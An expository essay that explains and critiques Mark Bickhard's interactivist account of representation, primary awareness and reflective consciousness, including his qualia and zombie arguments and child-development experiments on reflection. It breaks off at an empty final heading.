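# Mark Bickhard's interactivist account of consciousness and reflective consciousness

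## How Bickhard explains representation and levels of knowing

Mark H. Bickhard is a psychologist and philosopher who has held a chair at Lehigh University since 1990. He received his doctorate in human development from the University of Chicago in 1973 with the dissertation *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes* (Bickhard, 2016, *Vita*), and he has been extending that model since. He holds that "consciousness" refers to both an organism's ongoing awareness of what it could do next and reflection, the process through which some organisms come to know that awareness.

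This account of consciousness rests on a larger theory of knowing, interactivism, which holds that knowing consists in anticipating and carrying out interactions with the world. In *Giving Naturalism a Chance* (2014), Robert L. Campbell, a psychologist at Clemson University and Bickhard's co-author since the 1980s, treats knowing in this sense as more basic than both cognition and consciousness. He allows that a bacterium may know something about its surroundings, while a chunk of granite does not. Learning, emotion and reflection evolved later, each building on what was there before.

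### Where right and wrong come from

A belief, map or perception can be mistaken, and can even be of something that does not exist. A mistaken representation has failed at what it ought to do, which is more than differing from something else. Philosophers call this difference between correct and incorrect normativity, and it has no obvious place in physics. In *Consciousness and Reflective Consciousness*, Bickhard (2005) points out that physical theory describes many differences but gives no reason to rank one side above the other. For example, a wave can travel left or right, but neither direction is better.

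He finds one exception in thermodynamics. An atom persists when nothing flows in or out of it, but a candle flame ceases to exist if it is sealed off from the air. The flame is far from equilibrium, so it lasts only as long as its exchanges with its surroundings continue. It also helps to maintain the conditions it needs. Combustion keeps the temperature high enough for wax vapour to burn, and the heat melts more wax, which climbs the wick and vaporises. The rising hot air carries off waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls such a system self-maintenant. Campbell contrasts the flame with the hexagonal cells that form on the surface of water heating in a pan. These are also far from equilibrium, but they do nothing to keep the burner on, and they vanish when someone turns it off.

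Bickhard takes his definition of function from the flame. A process serves a function for a system if it helps that system continue to exist, so convection serves a function for the flame. Every function is therefore relative to some system. A parasite's heartbeat is functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host, and Bickhard denies that there is any further standpoint from which to ask whether the heartbeat is good overall. He also does not assume that the persistence of flames or parasites is good.

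Bickhard's account faces an old objection, which philosophers usually credit to David Hume, that no conclusion about what ought to be can follow from premises that state only facts. The argument is that any new term in the conclusion must come in by definition, and one can always replace a defined term with the phrase that defines it, until only factual terms remain. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* (2004), Bickhard replies that such replacement is possible only when definitions work as abbreviations. The mathematician David Hilbert's axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" through the relations between them, and no phrase could replace either term. Bickhard concedes that this reply removes an obstacle without showing how a norm arises from facts. A sceptic can still say that "contributes to its own persistence" describes only causes and effects. Making function relative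 to a system keeps the claim modest but does not quite answer the sceptic, and the next step, from function to truth, faces the same difficulty.

### The bacterium and the frog

A candle flame can only burn, and it cannot look for more wax when it runs out. Bickhard's next example, borrowed from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is a bacterium that keeps swimming when it is heading toward higher concentrations of sugar and tumbles when it is heading toward lower ones. Bickhard calls the bacterium recursively self-maintenant, meaning that it maintains its own self-maintenance, because it switches between ways of keeping itself going as conditions change.

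Swimming helps the bacterium only if there is more sugar ahead. That condition is a functional presupposition of swimming, something that must be true in the world for the selected action to help keep the system going. The bacterium need not think that the condition holds or contain any sign for it. In *Levels of Representationality* (1998), Bickhard gives the example of a thermostat, which can do its job only if the room does not lose heat faster than the heating can replace it. This condition concerns how the thermostat and room fit together, so inspecting the wiring would not reveal it.

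If the water contains saccharin instead of sugar, the bacterium may still swim up the gradient, spending energy on something that does not feed it. In that case, the presupposition of its swimming is false.

In Bickhard's view, truth and falsity first arise in nature here. A flame needs oxygen as much as a bacterium needs food, but it has no alternatives to select from, so it cannot select the wrong one for its circumstances. The bacterium's selection suits one kind of environment and not another. It can keep swimming in an environment that its selection doesn't suit, and this harms it. Bickhard grants that this is a very primitive form of representation. He claims only that it can be wrong, which is the feature that has been hardest for naturalistic theories to account for.

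A frog needs more than a switch, because it may have a fly within reach just as a hawk's shadow approaches. Something in the frog must indicate each possible action and its outcome, so that the frog can choose between them according to its current goals. These indications are predictions, so they can be wrong. If someone tosses a pebble in front of the frog, its visual system may indicate that it can flick its tongue and eat, but the flick brings no food. The frog's activity then differs internally from what was anticipated, and a frog with the right equipment could learn from the difference. Bickhard calls this system-detectable error, meaning error that the organism itself can detect, and not only a biologist watching it. He requires every theory of representation to allow for such error, because an organism that could never detect its own errors could never learn from them.

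Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, distinguish the success or failure of an action, which the animal can register, from the truth or falsity of what the action presupposed, which depends on the outside world. The frog registers that no meal arrived, but not that the thing was a pebble. On Bickhard's account, it never represented a fly, only a chance to flick its tongue and eat. The bacterium is even more limited, since Campbell knows of no way it could change to tell saccharin from sugar.

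This account risks circularity, because an "indication" of an "anticipated outcome" already sounds like a representation. Bickhard answers that neither indications nor goals need representational content to work. An indication can be as simple as a pointer to a procedure the organism could run, and a goal can be as simple as a switch that stays on until an internal quantity reaches its set point.

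Indications can also lead to one another, as when a drink from the refrigerator becomes available only after one opens the door. In complex animals these conditional possibilities branch and link into large webs, which Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model* (2009), calls the organism's situation knowledge. Much of a web consists of readiness. Even when a frog sees no fly, it is organised so that seeing one would set up the tongue flick. The web needs constant updating, which Bickhard calls apperception, because the organism acts and the world changes by itself. An object is a pattern within the web. A child can look at the front of a toy block, turn it over to see the back, chew it or drop it, and each of these possibilities is reachable from the others. The whole cluster survives if the block is put away in the toy box, but not if it is burned. Bickhard takes this analysis largely from the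 Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who also made action the basis of knowledge.

### The case against encodings

Unlike Bickhard, most theories in cognitive science assume that a state in the head represents something outside it because the two reliably correspond. Bickhard calls representations of this kind encodings, and the belief that all representation rests on them encodingism. He accepts that some representations are encodings. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for the letter S, which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the dots mean S only to someone who already knows the dots, the letter and the pairing.

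This dependence does not come from human convention. Bickhard notes that a count of neutrinos in a mine carries information about fusion in the sun only for physicists who already know about neutrinos, fusion and how the two connect. *Beyond the mirror* (2024), an article Bickhard co-wrote, makes the same point about tree rings, which indicate a tree's age only to people who know about annual growth.

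If the mind's most basic representations were encodings, something in the mind would have to know what they stood for. If that knowledge consisted of further encodings, these would also need an interpreter, and so on without end.

Correspondence is also too common to explain representation by itself. When someone sees a table, the activity in her brain has causal links to the table, but also to the light in front of her eyes, to the table as it was yesterday, and so on back to the Big Bang. Nothing about these links singles out the table as the thing she sees. Error is also hard to explain, because if the right correspondence holds, the representation exists and is correct, and otherwise there is no representation to be incorrect.

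Bickhard traces these problems to the distinction between internal and external relations, which most philosophers have neglected since Bertrand Russell's time. A relation is internal if a thing could not be what it is without it. For example, an arc of a circle would not be an arc of that circle without its relation to the circle's centre. An external relation can begin or end while the thing stays the same, as when a book is put on a table or taken off it.

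The distinction matters for content, which *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) explains as whatever makes a representation of a dog represent a dog and not something else. Three dots have an external relation to their content because they could have stood for another letter or for none, so someone has to add the content and keep it in mind. But the bacterium's swimming could not be the process it is without having "more sugar ahead" as its condition of success. Nobody has to supply that content, so the regress of interpreters never begins.

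Russell had a reason for his distrust. If an idea has an internal relation to the thing it is about, then to change the idea is to change the thing, which is absurd. Bickhard escapes this by placing the internal relation between the process and its success conditions, and leaving the relation to the actual sugar external. (He also turns internal relations against the philosophers' zombie, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without experience.)

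The regress is a strong argument against any theory that says correspondence alone gives a state its content. It is weaker against a theory that says nobody reads the code, and that a state gets its meaning from how the rest of the organism uses it. Bickhard's own position is similar to the second theory. He accepts that the frog's visual states must correspond to flies often enough, or its tongue flicks would generally fail. He denies only that this correspondence is what the frog represents.

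### Millikan's answer and the two lions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan has a serious answer to the problem of error. In Bickhard's account of it, a kidney has the function of filtering blood because evolution selected ancestral kidneys for doing so. A kidney that does not filter still has that function, so it can malfunction. Representing is also a function. Evolutionary history determines what a representation ought to match, and the representation is in error when the present situation is different. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives a similar answer, but with the individual's history of learning in place of evolution.

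Bickhard begins his reply to Millikan with one of her own examples, in which a lion pops into existence in the corner of a room, molecule for molecule the same as a lion in the zoo. It has no ancestors, so by her theory its heart has no function, although it pumps exactly as the other lion's does. Millikan accepts this consequence. Bickhard objects that the two lions have identical causal powers, so functions in Millikan's sense make no difference to anything that happens. He does not object to the oddity of the result, since quantum mechanics has made people used to odd results. He argues that content in her theory makes no causal difference either. An animal has no access to its evolutionary past, so it cannot compare what its state ought to represent with what is there, and its errors exist only for an observer who knows the history.

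This second charge requires one theory to explain both what counts as a mistake and how the animal responds to it. A history of selection might determine what counts as a mistake, while a present-day mechanism, such as hunger after a failed strike, lets the animal respond. Bickhard's own account does little better, since his frog also detects only the failed meal. *The Interactivist Model* makes a further point that is harder to answer. Selection can act only on something that already exists, so the first organ that filtered blood must have been useful before it had any history of selection, and for Bickhard that usefulness is already a function. A follower of Millikan can reply that it was only a causal effect, with no "ought" in it until selection had occurred. But the sceptic said the same about the flame, and the choice between the two theories depends largely on whether one accepts the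 sceptic's view there.

### Levels of knowing

A system of this kind knows its environment by interacting with it, but it does not interact with itself and so cannot know itself. A second system can know things about the first if it interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world. This idea goes back to Bickhard's 1973 dissertation and his 1980 monograph of the same title, and he and Campbell developed it in *Knowing Levels and Developmental Stages* (1986).

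Bickhard illustrates this with the number three. A system that tries an action three times before giving up has a threefold pattern in its activity, but it does not represent the number. A second system interacting with it could pick out "three tries" as a feature of how the first one works. The example answers the objection that interactivism cannot account for numbers because nobody can physically interact with them. Abstract properties are present in the organisation of one's own activity, and the second level can find them there.

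*Beyond the mirror* gives a more lifelike example, in which an object is hidden from a two-year-old. Her web of possibilities for the object stays in place while it is covered, and she acts accordingly. Her actions would fail if objects stopped existing when hidden, so they presuppose that objects persist, but she cannot represent that they persist. She can grasp a ball, but she cannot act on its permanence, so she has no anticipations about permanence itself. Permanence is a property of how her whole web is organized, and a second level that interacts with the web can make it explicit. Bickhard and his colleagues think children reach this point at about four. An adult watching a toddler search under a blanket can easily credit her with explicit knowledge, because the adult has it, but cannot tell from the search alone whether her knowledge is explicit or only implicit in her actions.

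The toddler's relation to herself follows the same pattern. In the 1999 version of *Self and Values*, Campbell and Christopher describe a small child whose goal is to make her mother laugh. Her success also wins approval and eases tension in the family, but she cannot have these as goals because they are only implicit in what she does. In the words of the 1986 book, such a child "will have a self, but will not know that self". At the second level she can know it, and she can form goals about which goals to have, which Campbell and Christopher call values. One of these might be never to make her father unhappy, which rules out playing with the things on his desk.

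By now the child has an identity, a settled way of seeing and managing herself, but she cannot yet examine it. She needs a third level to compare it with alternatives, judge it and perhaps remake it. *Beyond the mirror* suggests that a person at the fourth level might discover that she keeps switching from one identity to another, and do something about it.

The levels have no upper limit in principle, because each has features that it does not represent and that only a further level could make known. Only the second level needs new machinery in the brain. Campbell argues that once this exists, the higher levels can be "virtual", because the same machinery can operate on what it has already built up. In practice, language and culture strongly influence how high a level a person reaches.

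Bickhard's levels of knowing have no upper limit, but they avoid the endless regress that he objects to in encodings. An encoding has no content until an interpreter supplies it, so an endless series of interpreters never provides any content. A level of knowing works whether or not there is another above it, and on this account nearly all animals function only at the first level.

The scheme owes a good deal to Piaget, who used the term "reflecting abstraction" for the process by which people become conscious of aspects of their own actions. Campbell and Bickhard keep the idea but restrict it to the relation between neighbouring levels, where what is implicit at the lower level is known explicitly at the upper one. They distinguish it from Piaget's equilibration, the readjustment that restores balance to thinking after a disturbance, because equilibration can happen without awareness. Levels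 of knowing also differ from textbook stages, in which one overall structure governs all of a child's thinking at a given age. A person may reflect on one matter and never on another, or may not use the capacity to reflect at all. Campbell and Christopher add that Piaget did not hold the textbook view, so the contrast is partly with his followers.

The levels have a fixed order. Nobody can reach the third without the second, because there would be nothing to know at the third. Bickhard describes this order as forced by the nature of the phenomena, and it follows from the definitions without any observation of children. But only experiments can settle when a given child takes a given step.

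## The 2005 paper on awareness, reflection, qualia and zombies

In *Consciousness and Reflective Consciousness*, Bickhard applies the first two levels of knowing to consciousness. He thinks many of its puzzles come from treating it as one process with one set of properties. If those properties belonged together, they would have had to arise together, in a single, very unlikely evolutionary leap. He therefore divides them between the flow of anticipation, which he calls primary awareness, and the second system's interaction with that flow, which is reflective consciousness.

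### What follows from anticipation alone

Several familiar features of consciousness follow from the flow of anticipation alone. A woman reaching for a cup of tea anticipates that she can grasp it, lift it and drink. These anticipations presuppose that the cup is solid and close enough, which may be false, so her awareness is about something in the world. It also has a point of view, because "close enough" means close enough for her arm from where she stands. It requires a body, since she could not interact with anything without one. It takes place in time, and timing matters as well as order, because a hand that closes too late misses the cup. Bickhard contrasts this with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, whose steps have an order but no duration. Finally, her awareness affects what happens, because she acts on what she anticipates, so it is not an epiphenomenon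 (a by-product with no effects).

An earlier draft of the paper also discusses the unity of consciousness, in a passage Bickhard left out of the published version. He argues there that people have to learn to keep their web of anticipations up to date, and may learn to do so unevenly. Someone who grows up in constant danger becomes good at noticing threats but poor at noticing anything else. If her own thoughts or desires frighten her, her inner life may become fragmented, so on this view unity comes in degrees.

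These derivations are plausible if one accepts his account of representation, but they leave open whether an organism with a point of view feels anything, since a point of view in this sense is a way of arranging possibilities around a body. In note 8, Bickhard explains that he tries to show that the model accounts for one property of consciousness after another, and he reasons that a model that accounted for all of them would account for consciousness. He does not claim to have examined every property, and he invites counterexamples. The obvious candidates for counterexamples are qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what seeing red is like.

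### The second system

Bickhard agrees that the flow of anticipation leaves qualia out. In his view, primary awareness is an experience of the world, and we experience the qualities of that experience only if a second system interacts with it. The woman reaching for a red cup experiences the cup, but she has to reflect on her own seeing to experience what its redness is like for her.

The second system also enables people to plan ahead, to represent objects together with their properties, and to know that they know something, which is not required for simply knowing it. In note 13, Bickhard sets aside the question of how the brain carries out the two kinds of experiencing, calling it a "crucial and massive modeling challenge". He refers readers to a book then in preparation, *The Whole Person* (2025), which has a section on how reflective nervous systems evolved.

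### Seeing a straight line and seeing red

Bickhard first argues that seeing is an activity, not the passive reception of light. Beyond a metre or two, for example, people judge depth mainly from how near things shift against far things as the viewer moves, and a motionless eye would not get this information. He then separates seeing red from experiencing its quality.

His two main examples come from *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. They hold that seeing is exploring the world with a practical knowledge of how sensory input changes as one moves. They call these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies.

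Suppose someone looks at a long straight line, whose image falls across a set of receptors on her retina. If her eye moves along the line, the image stays on the same receptors, because each stretch of a straight line is like every other. If the line bends even slightly, the image moves off some receptors and onto others as she scans. Bickhard concludes that seeing the line as straight means anticipating that scanning along it would leave the pattern of receptors unchanged, whether or not she actually scans it.

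The pattern need not be straight. O'Regan and Noë point out that it would stay constant even if the retina were corrugated or the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled. This supports their theory over the idea that the brain sees a straight line by forming a straight picture of it. When the eye moves to a point above the line, the image on the retina curves, so a picture theory needs a further mechanism to straighten it.

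Colour is more complicated because the retina is uneven. Cones, the receptors that allow people to tell colours apart, are dense near the centre of the retina and sparse toward the edge. A yellow pigment also covers the macula, the central region, and absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength (blue) light. When someone looks straight at a red patch, her cones receive less short-wavelength light from it than when she looks to one side. The balance between her cones and her rods, which serve vision in dim light, also changes. As the eye moves, red things produce a different structure of changes from blue things. For Bickhard, seeing red is anticipating the structure that red things produce. Its details depend on the individual retina, so they vary between people and perhaps over one person's life.

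Bickhard makes a small mistake when he writes that the density of red-sensitive cones falls by about half between the centre of the macula and its edge. O'Regan and Noë actually report that the accuracy with which people can locate things halves about one degree from the centre of gaze. The mistake doesn't undermine the argument, which needs only some unevenness.

Bickhard also claims that the yellow pigment alone refutes every passive theory of colour vision. If colour were just what the receptors deliver, red in the centre of view and red at the edge would be different colours, but people see them as the same. This argument works against a theory in which the receptors' output fixes the colour directly, but a passive theory could add a step in which the brain corrects for where on the retina the light fell. O'Regan and Noë consider such a correction and argue only that it is unnecessary.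 The pigment is also a better example for blue or white than for red, because a red surface reflects little of the light the pigment absorbs.

O'Regan and Noë proposed an experiment to test their view of colour. A computer would track a person's gaze and show a patch as red whenever she looked straight at it and as green whenever she looked away. They predicted that after enough training she would take red in the centre of view and green at the edge to be the same colour. Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote. The closest evidence came from a 1951 study by Ivo Kohler, whose volunteers wore spectacles tinted half blue and half yellow. The volunteers apparently came to see colours normally, but Kohler described the results only informally, and a correction mechanism that learns could also explain them.

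Even if the prediction is right, it may not explain what seeing red is like. In *Doing it my way*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2001) welcomed the general approach but thought some of its proposals about vision would do little to explain how conscious experience feels.

Bickhard disagrees here with two of his sources, O'Regan and Noë. They deny that the mind contains a separate item called a "red quale", and they locate the quality of seeing in the activity of seeing. They compare this to driving a Porsche, where what the driving is like consists in how the car accelerates and takes corners, and in the driver's confident grasp of this. Bickhard accepts that the activity constitutes seeing red, but he holds that the experience of seeing red requires reflection, not the activity alone. The facts about the retina do not favour his view over theirs, so he needs a separate argument for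 it.

### The circularity argument

That argument concerns what it would mean for qualia to be constituents of experience, the things of which experience consists. It runs as follows:

1. A quality of experience presupposes some experiencing for it to be a quality of.
2. Suppose that the quality is also a constituent of that experiencing.
3. Anything that has constituents presupposes them, so the experiencing presupposes the quality.
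4. The quality and the experiencing then presuppose each other, and nobody can explain either without already having the other.
5. Therefore the quality is not a constituent of the experiencing.

Bickhard (2016) later put the absurdity more briefly in *Inter- and En- activism*, writing that qualia would be "the (experiential) qualities of themselves". He says this circularity makes the problem of consciousness look impossible.

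Bickhard follows the American philosopher John Dewey in explaining what qualia are if they are not constituents of experience. Bertrand Russell had treated sense data, such as patches of colour, as the basic ingredients of perception. Dewey objected that sense data are the results of analysing a perception. Bickhard cites Dewey's 1915 essay *The Existence of the World as a Logical Problem*, which argues that nobody can state the problem of whether an external world exists without assuming that it does.

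Bickhard also explains why the mistake is tempting. A person can examine her experience only by reflecting on it, and reflecting produces the experience of its qualities. She finds them every time she looks, so she concludes that they were there all along. This is a good reason to distrust introspection, but if nobody can observe unreflected experience, nobody can observe that it lacks felt qualities either.

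A critic can answer the circularity argument by saying that an experience and its quality are one fact, with neither coming first. An arc and its curvature also presuppose each other, and this causes no difficulty in geometry. Mutual dependence is a problem only if one of the two has to be built out of the other. The argument therefore counts against anyone who thinks that experience is assembled from qualia, but not against someone who thinks, as O'Regan and Noë do, that experience has a felt quality simply by occurring. Bickhard's abstract denies that qualia are either "constituents or direct properties" of consciousness, but the argument only supports denying that they are constituents.

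Dewey is also an uncertain ally. In *Qualitative Thought* (1930) he held that people first experience the world as felt, and that this felt quality guides any later analysis. In one of his examples, a man listening to a story realises that it is about Thomas Jones, not John Jones as he had supposed. The details stay the same, but the significance of each changes because the quality that runs through them all has changed. Bickhard could reply that Dewey means a quality of the situation, not of the experiencing, but Dewey's listener feels that quality without first examining his own experience.

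### Zombies and physical laws

Philosophers use zombies, which are physically identical to people but have no experience, to argue that no physical or functional account of a person can explain why she has experience. Bickhard thinks zombies seem possible only because philosophers assume that experience is externally related to whatever produces it. The three dots of Morse code would still be three dots if they lost their meaning. If mental states carried experience the way the dots carry meaning, one could remove the experience without changing anything else.

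Bickhard holds that the flow of anticipation is internally related to what it is about and to its point of view, so it could not be the same flow if either were different. The flow's organization also makes it an experience of a tree rather than of a pain. Any being with the same flow would therefore have the same experience.

He gives a similar answer to the inverted spectrum, the idea that one person's experience of red might be like another's experience of green though they differ in no other way. If the qualities have an internal relation to the processes that realise them, they cannot be rearranged freely. In the account of colour vision, red and blue light produce different structures of change across the retina, so exchanging the two experiences would also mean exchanging the anticipations. Small differences between people remain possible, because no two retinas are alike.

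Bickhard takes a standard objection to answers of this kind from David Chalmers and others. Even if the laws of physics guarantee that this sort of process always comes with experience, one can imagine a world with different laws where the same process occurs without experience. If that world is possible, the process and the experience are not the same thing, and nobody has explained how the process produces the experience. The objection seems to apply particularly to Bickhard's account because it starts from thermodynamics.

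Bickhard doubts that anyone could describe a coherent universe with such different laws. Theoretical physicists hope to find that the laws form the only consistent set, so that nobody could change one and keep the others. Since they have not found such a theory, he does not rely on this. His main reply is that physical law may explain why a process exists without being the source of everything that must be true of it. Physical law may explain why there are people who use the word "arc", but an arc has a centre in any universe where arcs make sense. Likewise, a process that steers by anticipation must have whatever belongs to such a process, under any laws. Some other process, under other laws, might well occur without experience. Bickhard replies "so what?", since a candle flame already does so in this universe.

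The comparison with the arc also shows where the argument is weak. Anyone who understands what an arc is can work out that it has a centre. Similarly, one can work out from Bickhard's definition of the anticipatory process that the process is about something and has a point of view. It is much less clear how to work out that it feels like anything. If he included experience in the definition, a zombie would lack the process, but a critic would ask how anyone knows that a molecular copy of a person has the process as defined this way. If he left experience out, he would have to show that it follows from the definition. In the 2005 paper, Bickhard states that the organization of the flow constitutes experience, but he does not derive this.

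A better defence would treat the link as a scientific discovery. Physicists accepted that heat is molecular motion because it explained so much, not because they had studied the meaning of "heat". Bickhard uses heat and fire as precedents for his approach in a passage from the 2025 book that the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2025) quotes in *Book review*. On this defence, the impossibility of zombies follows from the theory and is not a reason to believe it. It still has some value in the debate, because merely imagining that experience is absent does not refute a theory that makes its absence impossible.

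In the 2016 article, Bickhard adds that Chalmers argues by elimination. Chalmers rejects explanations of experience in terms of causes and effects and concludes that experience needs something further. Bickhard objects that this ignores explanations in terms of normative function, in which processes can succeed or fail. The objection is fair, but Bickhard still has to show that normative function explains experience. Chalmers could ask why a normative process should feel like anything, just as he asks about a causal one.

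### An apparent contradiction

When Bickhard introduces reflection, he denies that primary awareness involves the phenomenal qualities of experience "at all". But when he answers the objection about physical laws, he concludes that a self-maintaining process that steers by updated anticipations "will constitute phenomenal properties", and the process he describes there is primary awareness. The draft already contained both statements.

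The published version addresses the problem in a new note, note 10. According to this note, the experience of these qualities is present in primary awareness only as a potential, which reflection realises if it occurs. One may say that there is an implicit experience of one's experience before reflection, provided that "implicit" means only this potential. The passages Lundh quotes from the 2025 book give the same answer.

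The note makes the two statements consistent if "phenomenal properties" means only that the organism is experiencing a tree and not a pain, without any experience of what this is like. But philosophers who worry about zombies are concerned with what it is like. On this reading, the argument shows that a person's molecular copy would have primary awareness, but it does not yet establish anything about qualia. Bickhard could extend it to qualia, because the copy would also have a reflective system whose interactions would have their own internal relations.

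The extension has another problem. Reflection is supposed to interact with awareness just as awareness interacts with the world. If anticipating how a red cup will look as one's eyes move includes no felt quality, it is hard to see why anticipating the course of one's own seeing should include one. Bickhard might answer that a felt quality just is a quality of experiencing that someone experiences, so only a system that interacts with experiencing could have it. This is consistent, but it settles the question by definition and would not persuade anyone who thinks the seeing already felt like something.

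Pain makes the difficulty harder to ignore. In 2016 Bickhard lists pain and pleasure among the primary processes, which do not need reflection. If a pain hurts before anyone reflects on it, primary awareness has at least one felt quality, and if it does not hurt, it is unclear why it should count as pain. Lundh objects that on Bickhard's account feelings are merely implicit until someone reflects on them, which would matter greatly for animals and infants. Shani (2014), in *Knowing How it Feels*, criticizes more generally theories that make felt experience depend on how mental states represent one another. Bickhard does not hold such a theory about awareness, since he counts unreflected awareness as a kind of consciousness, but his view of qualia comes close to one.

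In note 16, Bickhard acknowledges that a fuller discussion would separate the properties that constitute experience from those that are only internally related to it, and he leaves this for another time. Experience might be inseparable from anticipation without consisting of it, just as an arc cannot exist without its centre even though the centre is not part of the arc. Zombies would still be impossible in that case, but we would lack an explanation of why anticipation and experience always go together.

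## When reflection begins, and whether creatures without it feel

If felt qualities depend on a second system that interacts with awareness, only creatures with that system have them. In *The Whole Person*, Bickhard places this system last, after knowing, learning and emotion, in an evolutionary sequence he calls a macroevolutionary ratchet. Animals as simple as flatworms may be able to learn.

An organism that cannot reflect may still interact with parts of itself. In *Stage fright*, Allen and Bickhard (2018) trace learning and emotion to earlier internal systems for such interaction, which they do not count as reflection. In *Motivation and Emotion*, however, Bickhard describes emotion as "partially reflective".

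Only some species can reflect, and humans cannot do so at birth. Bickhard and his colleagues think the capacity appears at about three and a half to four, when the brain has matured enough for some of its regions to interact with others. *Beyond the mirror*, by Allen, Mirski and Bickhard, suggests that the change may involve a loop from the prefrontal cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. The theory predicts the change but not the age at which it happens. Bickhard settled on age four in the 1970s because Piaget had found that children begin to imagine the outcomes of events they have never seen at about that age. Psychologists have since reported many other changes at around four, including changes in how well children deceive others, remember their own past and distinguish how a thing looks from what it is.

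### The leaning blocks

Reflection is hard to test for because a toddler's everyday behaviour, such as searching for a hidden object, does not show whether she can reflect. She could also learn any particular task without reflecting, given enough practice, so a test has to use a task that is new to her.

Bickhard devised such a test in 1978, and Allen and Bickhard later gave it to American children aged three to five. They recruited 74 children, but three did not want to play. The experimenter holds a toy block on its edge and asks whether it will fall or stay up when released. The block falls, and so does a second one held on the opposite side. The experimenter then leans the two blocks against each other and asks the same question. Each child did this three times, with small blocks, larger blocks and cardboard cards.

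On Bickhard's account, a child needs reflection to represent how two blocks hold each other up, since she can push or lift the blocks but not the support they give each other. Without reflection, she should expect the pair to fall, because each block fell when it was alone.

The children also did a harder version, in which only one of two blocks held side by side leaned on a third, and they had to say what each would do. The experimenter then repeated this with the two blocks glued together. Finally, the children took three tests of whether they understood that people can have false beliefs. In one, a cake ends up in the fridge while a boy is outside, and the child says where he will look for it first.

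| Result | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning blocks: at least two of three right | 12 of 27 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 23 |
| Leaning blocks: all three right | 5 of 27 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 23 |
| Harder version: both parts right | 1 of 22 | 6 of 19 | 16 of 23 |
| False belief: at least two points of three | 2 of 24 | 9 of 21 | 20 of 23 |

*Beyond the mirror* overstates the difference between three-year-olds and older children on the leaning-blocks question. Allen, Mirski and Bickhard write that three-year-olds fail it and that older children are basically at ceiling, meaning nearly all their answers are right. But almost half of the three-year-olds got at least two of the three answers right, and only about half of the older children got all three.

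Guessing could explain much of the three-year-olds' success, since a child who guesses between two answers on each of three trials will get at least two right half the time. But she will get all three wrong only one time in eight, and 10 of the 27 children scored zero. Some may have scored zero because a trial earned no credit if the child was wrong about a single block. Still, the youngest group probably included some children who firmly expected the blocks to fall and others who guessed or understood.

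The leaning-blocks and false-belief results fit the idea that reflection is necessary but not sufficient for understanding false beliefs. Of the 18 children who failed the leaning blocks, 15 also failed the false-belief tests, while 27 of the 49 who passed the blocks also passed the false-belief tests. The correlation between the two scores was 0.41. Allen and Bickhard had predicted that it would remain after they controlled for age, but it fell to 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

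They reply that reflection is what develops with age, so controlling for age also removes the effect of reflection. This is reasonable, but it makes the original correlation poor evidence for a shared cause. Any two things that increase between ages three and five, such as vocabulary and shoe size, will correlate until one controls for age.

Another difficulty is that researchers have credited babies of four and a half months with intuitions about physical support, based on how long they look at displays. Allen and Bickhard think such studies show only that infants' anticipations agree with the principles of physics, not that infants represent those principles. They compare the infants to a professional footballer, who can play superbly without knowing Newtonian mechanics.

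### Candy Monster and executive function

Perhaps the younger children simply repeated "fall" because they had just seen two blocks fall. Resisting such a habit is part of executive function, the set of abilities with which people control their own thinking and behaviour, and it also improves at around four. Allen, Çelik and Bickhard (2021), in *Age 4 transitions*, tested this explanation with 72 Turkish children aged three to five, most of them at preschools in Istanbul. They measured three executive functions:

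- **Inhibition:** the child says "day" on seeing a picture of the moon and "night" on seeing the sun.
- **Working memory:** the child watches three balloons go into an opaque tube and says in what order they will come out of the top.
- **Flexibility:** the child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then switches to another, such as shape.

They also invented a second test of reflection, Candy Monster. The experimenter puts three coloured "candies" one by one into a transparent tube through its smooth end. The other end has sharp edges, which would hurt the toy monster that wants to eat the candies. The experimenter explains that the tube will turn so that the monster can eat from the smooth end, and the child says which candy the monster will eat first, second and third. The right answer reverses the order in which the candies went in. Every child who failed got exactly one candy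 right, which is also the score for repeating the original order, since the middle candy is second in both orders.

About 40% of three-year-olds passed Candy Monster, compared with about 90% of four- and five-year-olds. On the leaning blocks, the researchers now counted all nine answers, including those about single blocks. The average score rose from 6.2 at three to 8.1 at four and 8.5 at five. The trend changed at about 47 months, just before the fourth birthday (95% confidence interval 42 to 52 months).

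Allen and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold. But they found a bend in a rising line, and scores also level off when children who improve gradually get close to the top of a scale. The average four-year-old was already within one point of the maximum. The children's repeated errors are better evidence for a change in understanding. They saw the leaning blocks stay up after each trial, yet more than two thirds of those who had first answered wrongly kept failing.

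Once the researchers controlled for age, the leaning-blocks scores did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures of executive function. They still correlated with Candy Monster, at 0.25, or 0.29 after controlling for executive function as well. This pattern counts against the idea that the younger children merely failed to suppress a habit. But the correlations with inhibition and flexibility were 0.16 and 0.17, and a sample of about 70 is too small to reliably distinguish these from 0.25. A correlation of 0.29 also means the two reflection tests share only about 8% of their variation.

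A third test also weakens the case. Children had to predict what shape an elastic band stretched around pegs would take after the experimenter removed one or two pegs. The researchers designed the test as another measure of reflection, but scores showed no threshold at age four and did not correlate with scores on the leaning blocks task after controlling for age. They concluded that the test does not mainly measure reflection. They may be right, because a child could look at the remaining pegs and choose the matching picture, but they reached this explanation only after seeing the results.

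Neither study examined the children's brains. Allen and colleagues infer maturation partly from similar results in Turkey and the United States, which is weak evidence because both samples were largely middle class. Culture clearly affects some of the other changes. Japanese children pass the standard false-belief test at six or later, but they do better than Western children on a version about a person who promised to stay in one place and then moved. *Beyond the mirror* explains that maturation makes reflection possible and culture influences what children reflect on. If so, the age at which children pass any one test is a poor guide to when reflection begins.

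### Zelazo's explanation

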